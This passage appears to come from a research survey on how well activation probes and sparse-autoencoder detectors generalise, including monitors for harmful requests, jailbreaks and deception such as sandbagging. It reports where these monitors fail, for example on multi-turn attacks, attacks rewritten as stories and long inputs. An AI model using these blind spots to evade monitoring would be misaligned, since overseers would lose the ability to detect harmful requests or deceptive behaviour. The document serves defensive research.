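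The linear formula also describes the worst case, in which all the active concepts push a probe's score the same way. In most combinations, their effects partly cancel. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) proves that if the directions are random and the combination of k active concepts out of m is fixed in advance, a number of dimensions proportional to k·log m is enough with high probability. For 100 active concepts out of a million, an error below 0.5 and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the inequality in the proof gives about 15,000 dimensions to read all million concepts at once and about 4,200 to read one. A monitor that needs only one concept may therefore work on most combinations in an ordinary language model but fail on others.

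Probes may be most likely to fail on unusual combinations of concepts, because concept directions in real networks aren't random. Vompa notes that concepts that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions. In ordinary text, December then raises the score of a Christmas probe, but "Christmas in July" doesn't get that increase.

### Testing combinations that training left out

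Compressed sensing assumes that the directions are known. Nobody knows them for a real network, so *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) recommends sparse coding, which learns both the directions and the strengths. For each input, sparse coding searches for the strengths that minimise the reconstruction error plus a penalty on total strength, the same kind of sum that SAE training minimises. A standard algorithm for this search, FISTA, starts with all strengths at zero. It adjusts them to reduce the reconstruction error, then shrinks them all and sets the smallest to zero, and repeats these steps a hundred times or more. Sparse coding learns the directions by alternating between this search and small changes to the directions. An SAE's encoder instead has to estimate the strengths in a single pass, using weights learned during training.

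Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared these methods on artificial activations with known true directions. Each input had a few active concepts, usually ten, with random strengths between 0 and 1, and the task was to tell whether concept 1's strength was above 0.5. Concept 1 appeared only with concepts from the first half of the list in training, and only with concepts from the second half in the test. Training inputs without concept 1 could contain any of the other concepts, so the test combined familiar concepts in a new way.

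With the true directions, FISTA reached an accuracy of about 0.97 on the new combinations, whether there were 50 concepts or 10,000, so the activations still contained the information. When sparse coding also learned the directions, it reached 0.92 with up to 500 concepts, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe. With more concepts, it was less accurate than the probe. At 5,000, the learned directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones.

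The probe's lower score is only partly due to the geometry of superposition. In the training data, any concept from the second half of the list was evidence that concept 1 was absent, and a probe could learn to rely on that. The experiment therefore combines the first and third problems, as the simple version of the worked example did. Fitting a linear probe to all the combinations would show how much of the drop is due to superposition alone.

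SAE latents gave no consistent advantage over probing the activations directly. To test whether the fixed encoder was the cause, Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced it with FISTA but kept the SAE's directions. The correlation between recovered and true strengths stayed at roughly 0.15 to 0.4, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 for sparse coding that learned its own directions. The main problem was therefore the SAE's directions, although an SAE that keeps the K largest latents did learn good ones when there were only 100 concepts. The encoder can also fail. In a test with three concepts in two dimensions, a larger encoder reconstructed the familiar pairs almost perfectly but encoded every input from the unseen pair as if it belonged to a familiar one.

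Sparse coding may have failed at larger scales partly because it had too little data. Those tests used 5,000 training examples. With 10,000 concepts and ten active at a time, each concept appeared only about five times. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, used a million examples and up to 12,288 concepts. Their version of sparse coding re-estimates the strengths of the selected concepts without the penalty and discourages near-duplicate directions from being active together. It recovered the directions and strengths almost perfectly. More data alone was not enough for SAEs. With a million examples and 12,288 concepts, the directions learned by a standard SAE had an average cosine similarity of 0.37 with the true ones, and those learned by an SAE that keeps the K largest latents had 0.18. However, Choi and colleagues chose the active concepts independently and did not deliberately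 withhold any combinations.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that if the concepts occur in enough different combinations, only one efficient dictionary can describe the activations exactly. But no amount of data can separate the directions of two concepts that always occur together. They give the example of someone who sees the same tree beside the same pavement every day and could manage with a single word, "sidewalktree". The three-concept example has this problem too if all strengths are fixed, because its two training points could just as well come from two concepts as from three.

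None of these experiments shows that sparse coding generalises better to new combinations of concepts in real language models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested it on eight text-classification datasets using Gemma-2-2B activations. Sparse coding averaged 95.8 per cent, against 95.6 for a linear probe and 94.6 for an SAE. But the test texts came from the same distribution as the training texts, and no public natural-language benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts. Choi and colleagues also tested real models, but they didn't know the true directions, so they could only check whether separate training runs produced similar ones. Matched directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.84.

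### Telling the causes apart

The most informative test is to change only the concept and see how the activations move. In the worked example, adding concept 1 moves them by (1, 0) whether concept 2 or concept 3 is present, even though the detector works in one case and fails in the other. If the network encodes the concept differently in different contexts, adding it will move the activations differently.

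A second test is to fit one linear probe to examples from all the contexts and try it on new examples from each. This probe should succeed if the original one had only learned a feature that accompanied the concept, and fail if the correct boundary is not linear.

| Why the original direction failed | Effect of adding the concept | One linear probe fitted to all contexts |
|---|---|---|
| It followed a companion | Same movement everywhere | Works |
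| The encoding depends on context | Different movements | May work or fail |
| The boundary bends | Same movement everywhere | Fails |

The second test can't identify context-dependent encoding by itself. Suppose a concept moves the activations from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) in one context, and from (0, −1) to (0, 1) in another. A probe fitted to the first context gives every input from the second the same score, but the direction (1, 1) separates the data in both. If the concept instead moves the activations from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) in the second context, no single direction works in both. Ying and colleagues fitted a joint probe to several kinds of truth and lying, and it did well on all of them. That suggests a bent boundary was not the main obstacle there, but it doesn't show whether the narrower probes had relied on features that accompanied the concept or the model had used several encodings.

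The first test is hard to do on text, because changing one concept usually changes others. For example, moving a story about Christmas from December to July also changes the weather, the clothes and perhaps the hemisphere.

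## Whether sparse autoencoder features transfer better than fitted directions

Because an SAE learns its directions without labels, it might avoid the spurious patterns in any one labelled dataset, and some of its latents might match concepts the network uses. If so, a detector that uses only a few latents should be less likely to learn spurious patterns than one fitted to thousands of activations, and it should generalise better to new kinds of input.

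However, someone still has to choose the latents, usually with a labelled dataset, which can reintroduce accidental correlations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found an example in a collection of texts by people and by ChatGPT. One latent separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human texts more often ended with a space.

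### Eight shifted test sets

Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two kinds of detector on 113 yes/no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They ran each text through Gemma 2 9B, took the activations at the last token in layer 20, and passed them through SAEs from Gemma Scope, a collection that Google DeepMind has published. For each latent zᵢ, they calculated

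dᵢ = |mean of zᵢ with the concept − mean of zᵢ without it|

on the training examples. They kept the k latents with the largest differences, usually 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression to those alone. The competition was five ordinary kinds of classifier fitted to the raw activations, one of which was logistic regression.

One study imitated a practitioner choosing between methods by selecting the method with the best validation score for each task and recording its test score. Adding sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes to the options slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also gave no benefit on average when training examples were scarce, when one class was rare, or when some labels were wrong.

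Eight of the tasks had test sets that differed from the training data. Three changed the language, three altered people's names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two contained harder examples of grammar and logical entailment. Logistic regression on the raw activations did better overall on these sets than an SAE probe.

They then tried to improve the SAE probes for three tasks on which transfer had been poor. For each task, they had one language model describe eight latents and another rank the descriptions by relevance, with instructions to put spurious latents last. If irrelevant latents had caused the failures, a probe that kept only the top-ranked ones should have transferred better. Cutting the probe from eight latents to one raised the AUROC on shifted inputs by 0.024 for spotting the phrase "living room" and by 0.052 for entailment. For recognising politicians,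 they report an increase of 0.077 in the main text, but they also conclude there that this task needs all eight latents, and they report in the appendix that pruning failed on it. The change was therefore almost certainly a decrease.

Even the two improvements were small compared with what the probes had lost on the new inputs. The top-ranked "living room" latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on the English test set but only 0.64 on the French one. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French. Its description was accurate for English text, as were those of the latents that Karne found inactive on Serbian sentences. The lowest-ranked latent, described as responding to laboratory equipment, scored 0.65 in French, the highest of the eight. With 300 test examples, its lead over the "living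 room" latent could easily be due to chance, but the descriptions were clearly a poor guide to transfer.

One result did fit the original hope. The grammar dataset contained many bad labels. When three language models voted on 1,000 of its sentences, their verdict differed from the dataset's label for a quarter of them. On the mislabelled sentences, a single latent was right more often than a logistic regression trained on the original labels. A direction learned without labels may therefore be less affected by label errors. But the latent and the regression had about the same accuracy over all the sentences, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones.

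### Harmful requests with unfamiliar jailbreaks

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test closer to practical monitoring, in which they tried to detect harmful requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some requests contained a jailbreak, which is wording designed to make a model comply with something it would normally refuse. A request counted as harmful whether or not the model refused it.

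The training data contained four kinds of jailbreak, including role-play and a string of characters optimised to defeat refusals. Two other kinds appeared only in the test. Some harmful-looking text came with an instruction that made it harmless. In training, for example, the instruction might be to count the words in a dangerous request, while in the test it might be to repeat the request in capitals. The 3,850 test examples also came from different datasets than the 4,046 training examples.

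A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUROC of 0.999 on this new distribution. No probe on a single latent fit even the training data well. Probes on about 20 latents did, and they were nearly perfect on held-out data of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new distribution. Smith and colleagues had predicted that the probes on latents would transfer better.

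The raw probe's score left almost no room for improvement, so an SAE probe could at best have tied it. The raw probe had also benefited from the SAE. While inspecting latents, Smith and colleagues noticed that only the harmless examples contained questions, and they removed this and other formatting differences before the comparison. A raw probe fitted to the uncleaned data would presumably have transferred less well. They might have found the differences without an SAE, though, since Kantamneni and colleagues also detected the punctuation pattern by checking which tokens a logistic regression scored highest.

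### Questions that have no answer

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), Heindrich, Torr and colleagues found that neither method was reliably better. They looked for latents in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable. They selected latents using 2,000 questions from SQuAD, where each question comes with a passage that may or may not contain the answer, and fitted a linear probe to the same questions. They tested both on two other collections of questions about passages (IDK and BoolQ), on equations with or without the necessary values, and on questions about the age of a real actor or an invented person.

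On SQuAD, the best latents in layer 31 were right about 80 per cent of the time and the probe about 90 per cent. Elsewhere, the results varied widely:

| New questions | Best SAE latents, layer 31 | Linear probe, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | Several did well | Did well |
| IDK passages | A few matched the probe | Did well |
| Actors' ages | Some did well | Did badly |
| BoolQ yes/no questions | Did badly | Varied with the training sample |

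In layer 20, the probe and nearly all the top latents scored close to chance on the questions about actors. When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset directly, they found latents that were right more than 80 per cent of the time on it, but these were often not the latents selected on SQuAD. Combining up to five latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent on the new questions.

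Heindrich and colleagues conclude that good latents exist and that the usual search misses them. This is true for each dataset separately, but it doesn't show that any latent represents answerability in general. For example, a latent that distinguishes famous names from invented ones would work well on the questions about actors but be useless for equations.

Their main results use each latent's value before the activation function sets low values to zero. At that stage, a latent is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, as in a linear probe. The results therefore compare directions learned without labels with directions fitted to labels, and the advantage varied by dataset.

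### Where SAE probes have won

*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) reports that SAE features beat probes on raw activations in most of its tasks and transferred between languages. Its method sums each feature's values over the whole text and thresholds the total to 1 or 0. But Kantamneni and colleagues say the competing probes used only one token.

Letting only one kind of probe combine information across tokens can change the comparison a great deal. On 60 of their own datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues let the SAE probe use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, which raised the share of datasets on which it beat the raw probes from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. The share fell to 8.7 per cent when the raw probes could also combine tokens, using a learned weight for each one. Converting the latents to ones and zeros made the SAE probes worse.

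Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* is a more direct counterexample. It describes a system for finding personal information in text. SAE probes trained on synthetic examples transferred to real data much better than other probes did. Moving from synthetic to real data is a common problem, and although Goodfire has a commercial interest in the method, the result shows that SAE probes do not always transfer worse.

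### What the latents miss

An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, and a detector may need the information it leaves out. Smith and colleagues tested this by fitting a linear probe to the reconstruction instead of the original activations. The probe's score fell by 0.0018 on data like the training data and by 0.048 on the new jailbreaks and datasets, so testing only on familiar data can understate how much the missing information matters.

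An SAE can reconstruct activations more accurately without becoming a better detector. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) describes a design that reduced reconstruction error, but linear probes on all its latents averaged 93.71 per cent accuracy over eight tasks, compared with 93.69 per cent for the SAE it started from. These tests used familiar data, so they might have missed an improvement that appears only after a distribution shift.

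The sparsity penalty can also cause latents to miss cases. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied latents for a word's first letter. One latent in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B seemed to mean "starts with S", but it did not activate on the word "short". A latent specific to "short" activated instead.

A small example shows why training favours this arrangement. Suppose "starts with S" adds (1, 0) to the activations and the meaning of "short" adds (0, 1). Other words starting with S then give (1, 0), while "short" gives (1, 1). As in the earlier example, a single latent along the diagonal can reconstruct (1, 1) with a smaller penalty than two latents along the axes. If the "short" latent takes that direction, the "starts with S" latent must output zero on "short". Its encoder can do this by subtracting the second activation from the first and setting negative results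 to zero, which gives 1 for other S words and 0 for "short". Both versions reconstruct the activations perfectly, so training favours the one with the smaller penalty, in which the "starts with S" latent doesn't activate on "short".

Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. In artificial data with four concepts, the SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one concept occurred only alongside a second, more general one, the general concept's latent stopped responding to cases where both were present. In Gemma, the "short" latent carried the missing information. Switching it off had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter, and this effect disappeared once the researchers removed the latent's component along a "starts with S" probe.

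"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every SAE it tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. No SAE matched a linear probe at recognising first letters. Absorption affects transfer because a general latent's misses depend on which special cases have latents of their own. If those cases are rare in the probing dataset but common in use, the detector will miss more in use, even though neither the network nor the concept has changed.

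Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for failures of any kind to activate on relevant text, without relying on labels. They gave a language model 15 excerpts that activated a latent, asked it to write ten similar texts, and counted how many of these activated the latent. In an SAE with about a million latents, 1,347 of those tested had high interpretability scores. Of these, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. People rated 79 per cent of the new texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from texts that activated it, close to the 83 per cent for excerpts that did activate it.

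Most of the interpretable latents were therefore fairly reliable on close imitations. But Tian and colleagues had excluded almost four-fifths of this SAE's latents because they were rare or stopped responding when the excerpts were shortened, so the remaining ones may have been unusually simple. Wider SAEs had lower average sensitivity.

*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared six ways of altering 1,000 English prompts. In all 27 SAEs tested, adding context or wrapping the prompt in other text produced stronger recurring shifts in selected latents than small edits did. The raw activations presumably shift too, so this result alone does not explain why a probe on SAE latents would do worse than one on raw activations.

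### Training the SAE on different text

The earlier case of SAEs trained on ordinary text having no good latent for refusal comes from *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* by Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024). They trained two SAEs on activations from the same small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. The SAEs had the same number of latents and were trained on the same amount of text, but one used the Pile and the other used conversations with chatbots.

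Kissane and colleagues used the model's refusal direction as the target. This is the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. One latent from the chat SAE reproduced this direction better than 32 latents from the Pile SAE combined. The Pile SAE did have a latent related to harm, but it responded to words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" instead of to the end of a harmful request. They suggest that harmful instructions are so rare in the Pile that giving them a latent would do little to reduce the SAE's overall error.

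The training text affected how well an SAE reproduced the chat model's refusal direction more than the version of the model did. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat text reproduced the direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile. Each SAE also explained less of the variance in activations on the kind of text it was not trained on. The chat SAE explained 81 per cent on chat text but 74 per cent on the Pile, and the figures for the Pile SAE were almost exactly the reverse. Kissane and colleagues tested one small model and trained one SAE per combination, so these differences may not hold for other models or training runs.

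Smith and colleagues suspected that the same problem had affected their SAEs, which had been trained on web text formatted as chat. Further training on real conversations closed about half the gap to the raw probe. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data worked about as well, and adding the probe's training prompts made no significant difference. Unsuitable training text therefore explains only part of the failure on harmful requests.

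### Whether a perfect SAE would have done better

Smith and colleagues consider other explanations. Their SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts badly or not at all, or may have learned accidental patterns just as well as the real ones. Or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no small set of latents for it.

Sam Marks, who had earlier studied truth directions with Tegmark, replied that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which is a separate question from how good the SAEs are. Marks thought that even a dictionary that captured every concept perfectly might not give sparse probes an advantage. Neel Nanda, one of the study's authors, answered that a slightly worse result would have been acceptable, but the size of the gap suggested that the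 SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. Nanda was also pessimistic because other applications of SAEs had failed and because SAEs have defects such as absorption.

Artificial data can separate these explanations because its true concepts are known. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), linear probes recognised the 4,096 most frequent concepts with an average F1 of 0.974, while the latents of the best SAE design reached about 0.88. Every target was a concept used to generate the data, so overly complicated targets can't explain the gap. Barin-Pacela and colleagues likewise traced most of their SAEs' failures on new combinations to badly learned directions. Current SAEs therefore fall short of a perfect dictionary, as Nanda argued, but this doesn't refute Marks's point about what a perfect one would achieve.

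A good probing score would not show that an SAE had found the network's concepts either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs whose encoder or decoder kept its random starting values throughout training. With probes on five latents, these SAEs scored only 3 to 8 per cent below fully trained ones.

Another commenter in the discussion with Marks questioned whether human labels were the right target. The network may have a concept that resembles harmful intent but differs from the one behind the labels. A latent that matched the network's concept exactly would then score worse than a probe fitted to the labels. The commenter proposed testing how well the detectors predict the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse.

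Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a similar test and found that a probe fitted to sparse autoencoder latents did better than one fitted to raw activations. They chose seven latents in Gemma 2 2B and ten in Llama 3.1 8B because changing these latents affected whether the model refused, across seven kinds of harmful request. They fitted both probes using plainly worded harmful and harmless requests. The test included disguised harmful requests that the model had complied with. The correct answer for these was "harmless", because the model had not treated them as harmful. The probe on the latents was right 86 per cent of the time for Gemma and 75 per cent for Llama, compared with 68 and 51 per cent for the probe on the raw activations.

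The raw probe for Llama counted as a failure because it classified 97 per cent of the disguised requests as harmful, but nearly all of those answers would have been correct by the definition Smith and colleagues used. In the training data, harmful requests were mostly the ones the model refused, so the labels did not determine whether a probe should track harm or refusal. The raw probe tracked harm, while Yeo and colleagues had chosen their latents for their effect on refusal. Marks considers this kind of selection, which uses people's knowledge of what latents do, a fairer test of interpretability than picking whichever latents best fit the labels.

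## Ways to make a detector hold in new contexts

Yeo and colleagues chose latents by their effect on refusal, which labels alone do not show. Other ways of making a detector generalise also require advance knowledge, such as which contexts the concept appears in, what it looks like in examples, or what kinds of input users will send.

### Several known contexts

Suppose a researcher has examples from several contexts and knows which context each came from. *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, by Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, presents a method that uses this information to fit one direction for all the contexts and a separate correction for each. For activations h from context z, the method, CARE, computes

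p(concept) = σ(w·h + v_z·h + b)

where w is the shared direction, v_z is the correction for context z, and b is a constant. Both directions have length 1, and each correction is at right angles to w, so it can't duplicate what w already measures. For an input from an unknown context, users can drop the correction and rely on w alone.

In a simple case, the concept moves two activations along (1, 1) in one context and along (1, −1) in another. The shared direction is (1, 0), and the corrections are (0, 1) and (0, −1). An input at (1, 1) in the first context scores 1 on the shared direction, and the first context's correction raises the score to 2. The second context's correction would reduce it to 0, so the corrections are useful only when the context is known.

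Training minimises a weighted sum of two cross-entropy losses, each averaged over the contexts. One is computed on the full prediction and the other on a prediction made from the correction alone, which keeps the corrections informative. CARE therefore addresses two of the three causes of failure, namely a feature that accompanies the concept and an encoding that depends on context. It does not address the third, a curved boundary, because it still draws a straight boundary within each context.

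Researchers can add an invariance penalty, which discourages a shared direction that works better in some contexts than in others. Karlekar and colleagues tried three:

- V-REx penalises the variance of the shared direction's loss across contexts.
- A penalty based on GroupDRO is the gap between the loss in the worst context and the average loss.
- Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) penalises a direction if making its scores more or less confident would improve the predictions in some context.

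With the second penalty at full weight, a direction with losses of 0.1 and 0.5 in two contexts has a total loss of 0.5, which is its average loss of 0.3 plus a gap penalty of 0.2. A direction with a loss of 0.35 in both contexts has a total loss of 0.35, so training selects it even though its average loss is higher.

### Reversing a misleading correlation

Karlekar and colleagues tested CARE on three tasks, using GPT-2, Gemma 2B, Qwen2.5 7B and Ministral 3B, though not every model on every task. In the first task, the probe classifies the subject of a sentence as singular or plural. The contexts are simple subjects, such as "The grandfather", and subjects with a relative clause, such as "The grandfather that the father visits". In the second, the probe detects harmful requests, which the models should refuse, and the contexts are plain requests and requests disguised with role-play or similar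 wording. In the third, it detects toxic statements about eight groups of people, with each group as a context.

For the first two tasks, they made the context almost determine the answer during training. Of the singular subjects, 95 per cent were simple, and of the plural ones, 95 per cent had a relative clause. They then reversed these proportions in the test. For toxicity, 65 per cent of the training statements were about LGBTQ people, and 65 per cent of the test statements were about another group. The table gives accuracy in per cent after these changes, with the best of the three standard invariance methods (IRM, V-REx and GroupDRO, each fitting a single direction) in the third column.

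| Task and model | Logistic regression | Best invariance method | CARE, shared direction | CARE with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement, GPT-2, layer 10 | 19.2 | 22.3 | 84.5 | 85.9 |
| Verb agreement, Gemma 2B | 9.2 | 10.9 | 68.5 | 12.8 |
| Verb agreement, Ministral 3B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 79.4 | 6.1 |
| Harmful requests, Gemma 2B | 46.5 | 47.5 | 81.5 | 43.4 |
| Harmful requests, Qwen2.5 7B, layer 15 | 37.2 | 40.8 | 51.5 | 47.3 |
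| Toxicity, Ministral 3B | 72.6 | 75.6 | 79.0 | 73.2 |

Before the reversal, logistic regression was right more than 90 per cent of the time on the first two tasks. CARE's shared direction lost much less accuracy after the reversal than logistic regression did, although on Qwen it ended up no better than guessing.

The invariance methods did hardly better than ordinary logistic regression, probably because the misleading correlation was equally strong in both training contexts. IRM relies on that correlation being stronger in some contexts than in others, as *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) explains. In this test, a rule that labels every simple subject "singular" and every relative clause "plural" is right 95 per cent of the time in each context. Its losses are equal and the same level of confidence suits both contexts, so none of the methods penalises it.

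CARE can encode that rule in the corrections, so the shared direction can track the concept. This seems to have happened in Ministral, where CARE with the correction scored 6.1 per cent on the reversed test, close to the about 5 per cent that a detector using only the context would score.

But the context labels may matter less than we would expect from the method's rationale. When Karlekar and colleagues flipped half of the labels at random, which removes all information about the context, the shared direction's accuracy on the reversed verb test fell only from 77.6 to 75.0 per cent for Ministral and rose from 83.5 to 88.0 per cent for GPT-2. They take this as a sign that the shared direction is robust to labelling errors. The result also suggests that most of the improvement comes from something else in the procedure, perhaps from having a second direction that can capture the misleading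 pattern.

Adding invariance penalties to CARE had mixed effects. On average across ten combinations of task, model and layer, GroupDRO raised the shared direction's accuracy by about 5 points and V-REx raised it by about 3.5, while IRM lowered it by about 13.

The corrections did help on partly artificial activations, where Karlekar and colleagues could set the concept's direction themselves. When the two contexts had conflicting directions, the best single direction was 58 per cent accurate on the reversed test, while CARE with V-REx was 96 per cent accurate, provided it used the correction for the right context.

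### Contexts and datasets that training left out

Only the shared direction is available for a context absent from training. Karlekar and colleagues tested the toxicity probes on statements about five new groups, including Muslims and Native Americans. CARE's shared direction had the highest accuracy in 11 of 15 cases, which covered each group under three combinations of model and layer.

They also tested the probes for harmful requests on WildGuard, a dataset not used in training. On 400 of its prompts, the shared direction for Gemma classified 79.7 per cent correctly, compared with 65.7 per cent for logistic regression and 66.5 per cent for the best invariance method. For Qwen, the shared direction beat the best of these methods by only 3 or 4 percentage points.

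The correction lowered Gemma's accuracy on WildGuard to 64.7 per cent, but it slightly improved steering. Karlekar and colleagues measured steering by pushing activations towards the opposite label, then comparing how likely the model was to begin its reply in the original way or the opposite way. Across the main tests, CARE shifted the ratio of these two likelihoods furthest in 19 of 30 settings, and the difference in means did so in the other 11. The best direction for detecting a concept was often not the best one for changing behaviour.

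### Choosing components by what they seem to encode

A researcher with only one dataset cannot compare contexts, but may still be able to identify which parts of the activations relate to the concept. Yoo and Skapars tried this with deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fitted probes to role-play scenarios and tested them on three other datasets. In the first, a model that has traded on inside information reports on the trade. In the second, it answers a direct question about the trade. In the third, sandbagging, a model deliberately underperforms.

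They began by finding the first 100 principal components of the role-play activations, which are the perpendicular directions that together capture the most variation. A probe fitted to test data in this reduced space reached AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.95 on the three datasets, so these components retained the relevant information. A probe fitted to the full role-play activations reached 0.706 on the insider-trading reports and 0.606 on sandbagging.

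To see how much a better choice of components could achieve, they added components one at a time, each time picking the one that most improved the score on labelled test data. The probe's weights still came from the role-play data alone. With about 15 components, the probe scored 0.929 on the reports and 0.832 on sandbagging. These scores are a target for usable methods, since choosing components this way requires labels from the new kind of input.

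Yoo and Skapars's usable method replaces those labels with a language model's ratings. For each component, they gave the language model the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring role-play examples. The model described the contrast between the two groups and rated from 1 to 10 how well that contrast would generalise. No component got more than 6. They ran the scoring twice and fitted a probe to the 19 components that got a 6 both times.

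On the insider-trading reports, this probe scored 0.881, closing 78 per cent of the gap between the original probe and the one with the best components found. On sandbagging it scored 0.662, closing 25 per cent. The third dataset was uninformative because the original probe already did well on it. Probes using the 19 components with the most variance, or the 81 that the language model had rejected, did worse. A probe using the components that the original relied on most transferred about as well as the original, so large weights in the original probe did not indicate which components would transfer.

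This result is more encouraging than the one Kantamneni and colleagues got when they had a language model rank sparse autoencoder latents, though it comes from one model and one training dataset. The language model could only describe contrasts that appeared in the role-play examples, so it could still give a high rating to a component that separates the two classes there in an obvious way but means something else in a sandbagging transcript.

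Whitening the activations requires no judgement about the concept. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege and colleagues analyse artificial data in which a misleading feature agrees with the label 90 per cent of the time and varies on five times the scale of the real one. Their theorem implies that, with enough data, a probe trained on the whitened activations gives the real feature a weight of about 0.97 and the misleading one about 0.02, once both are on the same scale. Whitening needs a good estimate of how the activations vary together, which is hard to get when each example has about as many activations as there are examples.

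### Long inputs and production probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, by Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google already ran the service that the probes would monitor, so it knew more about their future inputs than most researchers know about theirs. The training data was mostly short messages, but real inputs can run to a million tokens, and an attacker can place a request anywhere in them.

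A standard linear probe scores each token and averages the scores. Suppose 100 tokens of a harmful request score 5 each and all other tokens score −1. In a 200-token message, the average is 2, and the probe flags it. In a 900,000-token message, the average is −0.999, and the probe misses the request. An attention probe learns to weight some tokens more than others, but it still averages, so the harmful tokens have to outweigh hundreds of thousands of harmless ones.

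Taking the highest score instead of the average prevents this dilution but makes false alarms more likely. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, an input of 900,000 harmless tokens would have a 59 per cent chance of setting off an alarm. One probe that used the highest score caught every long attack in the test but also flagged 44 per cent of long harmless inputs.

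Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise design for further study. It takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average, so one odd token has less influence and a short request can still be detected in a long document. The table compares its error rates, in per cent, with those of two older designs and of Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when prompted to classify the input.

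| Error | Averaged linear probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks in long inputs | 99.1 | 87.9 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Missed attacks over several turns | 63.3 | 35.9 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Missed attacks with known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Missed attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6 | 43.4 | 42.5 | 20.7 |
| False alarms on long harmless inputs | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
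| False alarms on harmless multi-turn security talk | 8.2 | 3.3 | 11.5 | 19.7 |

The new design nearly solved the problem of long inputs but still missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, in which a conversation starts innocently and becomes malicious. The training data included such conversations, but only 41 malicious ones among 3,175 examples. The selected probe also missed two-fifths of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

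Training an attention probe directly on long inputs also worked, though it took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. The probe missed only 1.3 per cent of long attacks, but still missed 29 per cent of multi-turn attacks and 36 per cent of the stories. Broader training data helped mainly with the kind of input it added.

Probes take so little compute that a company can also check their uncertain results. Kramár and colleagues accepted the probe's classification when its score was very high or very low and passed the remaining 8 per cent of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower overall error than either alone, although the uncertainty in these estimates was large. A language model that reads the whole input may also catch an unfamiliar kind of attack, but only if the probe gives the attack an intermediate score, because the language model doesn't receive the other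 inputs.

### Testing on whole kinds of input

Each of these remedies covers only changes that someone thought to include or could recognise. CARE depends on the contexts in its training data, and Yoo and Skapars's method depends on a language model recognising the concept in examples from one dataset. Google designed its new probes after seeing the old ones fail on long inputs. The probe that Ying and colleagues fitted to all their kinds of truth and lying had the same limitation.

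Ordinary testing hides this limitation because a random split puts the same kinds of input in the training and test sets. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured the effect on probes that detect malicious prompts, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text. With random splits, a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. Training on 17 datasets and testing on the one left out, for each dataset in turn, gave an AUROC of 0.912 over all the held-out predictions. The same change lowered the AUROC by 8 to 16.5 points on three other models.

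Part of the reason is that 11 of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a probe could classify their prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. A linear classifier on the activations identified the correct dataset 89 per cent of the time. But accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on five datasets that contained a reasonable mixture of attacks and harmless prompts.

Holding out a dataset reveals such a shortcut but doesn't remove it. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) makes this point about probes for language learners' proficiency, which can use an essay's topic as a clue to its author's level. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including reweighting the examples and training the probe against a classifier trained to identify the dataset. None changed overall accuracy by more than 1.75 points. The largest change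 was a drop, when Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the dataset. Removing them raised accuracy on one dataset by 21 points and lowered it on another by 34, probably because some of those directions also carried information about attacks.

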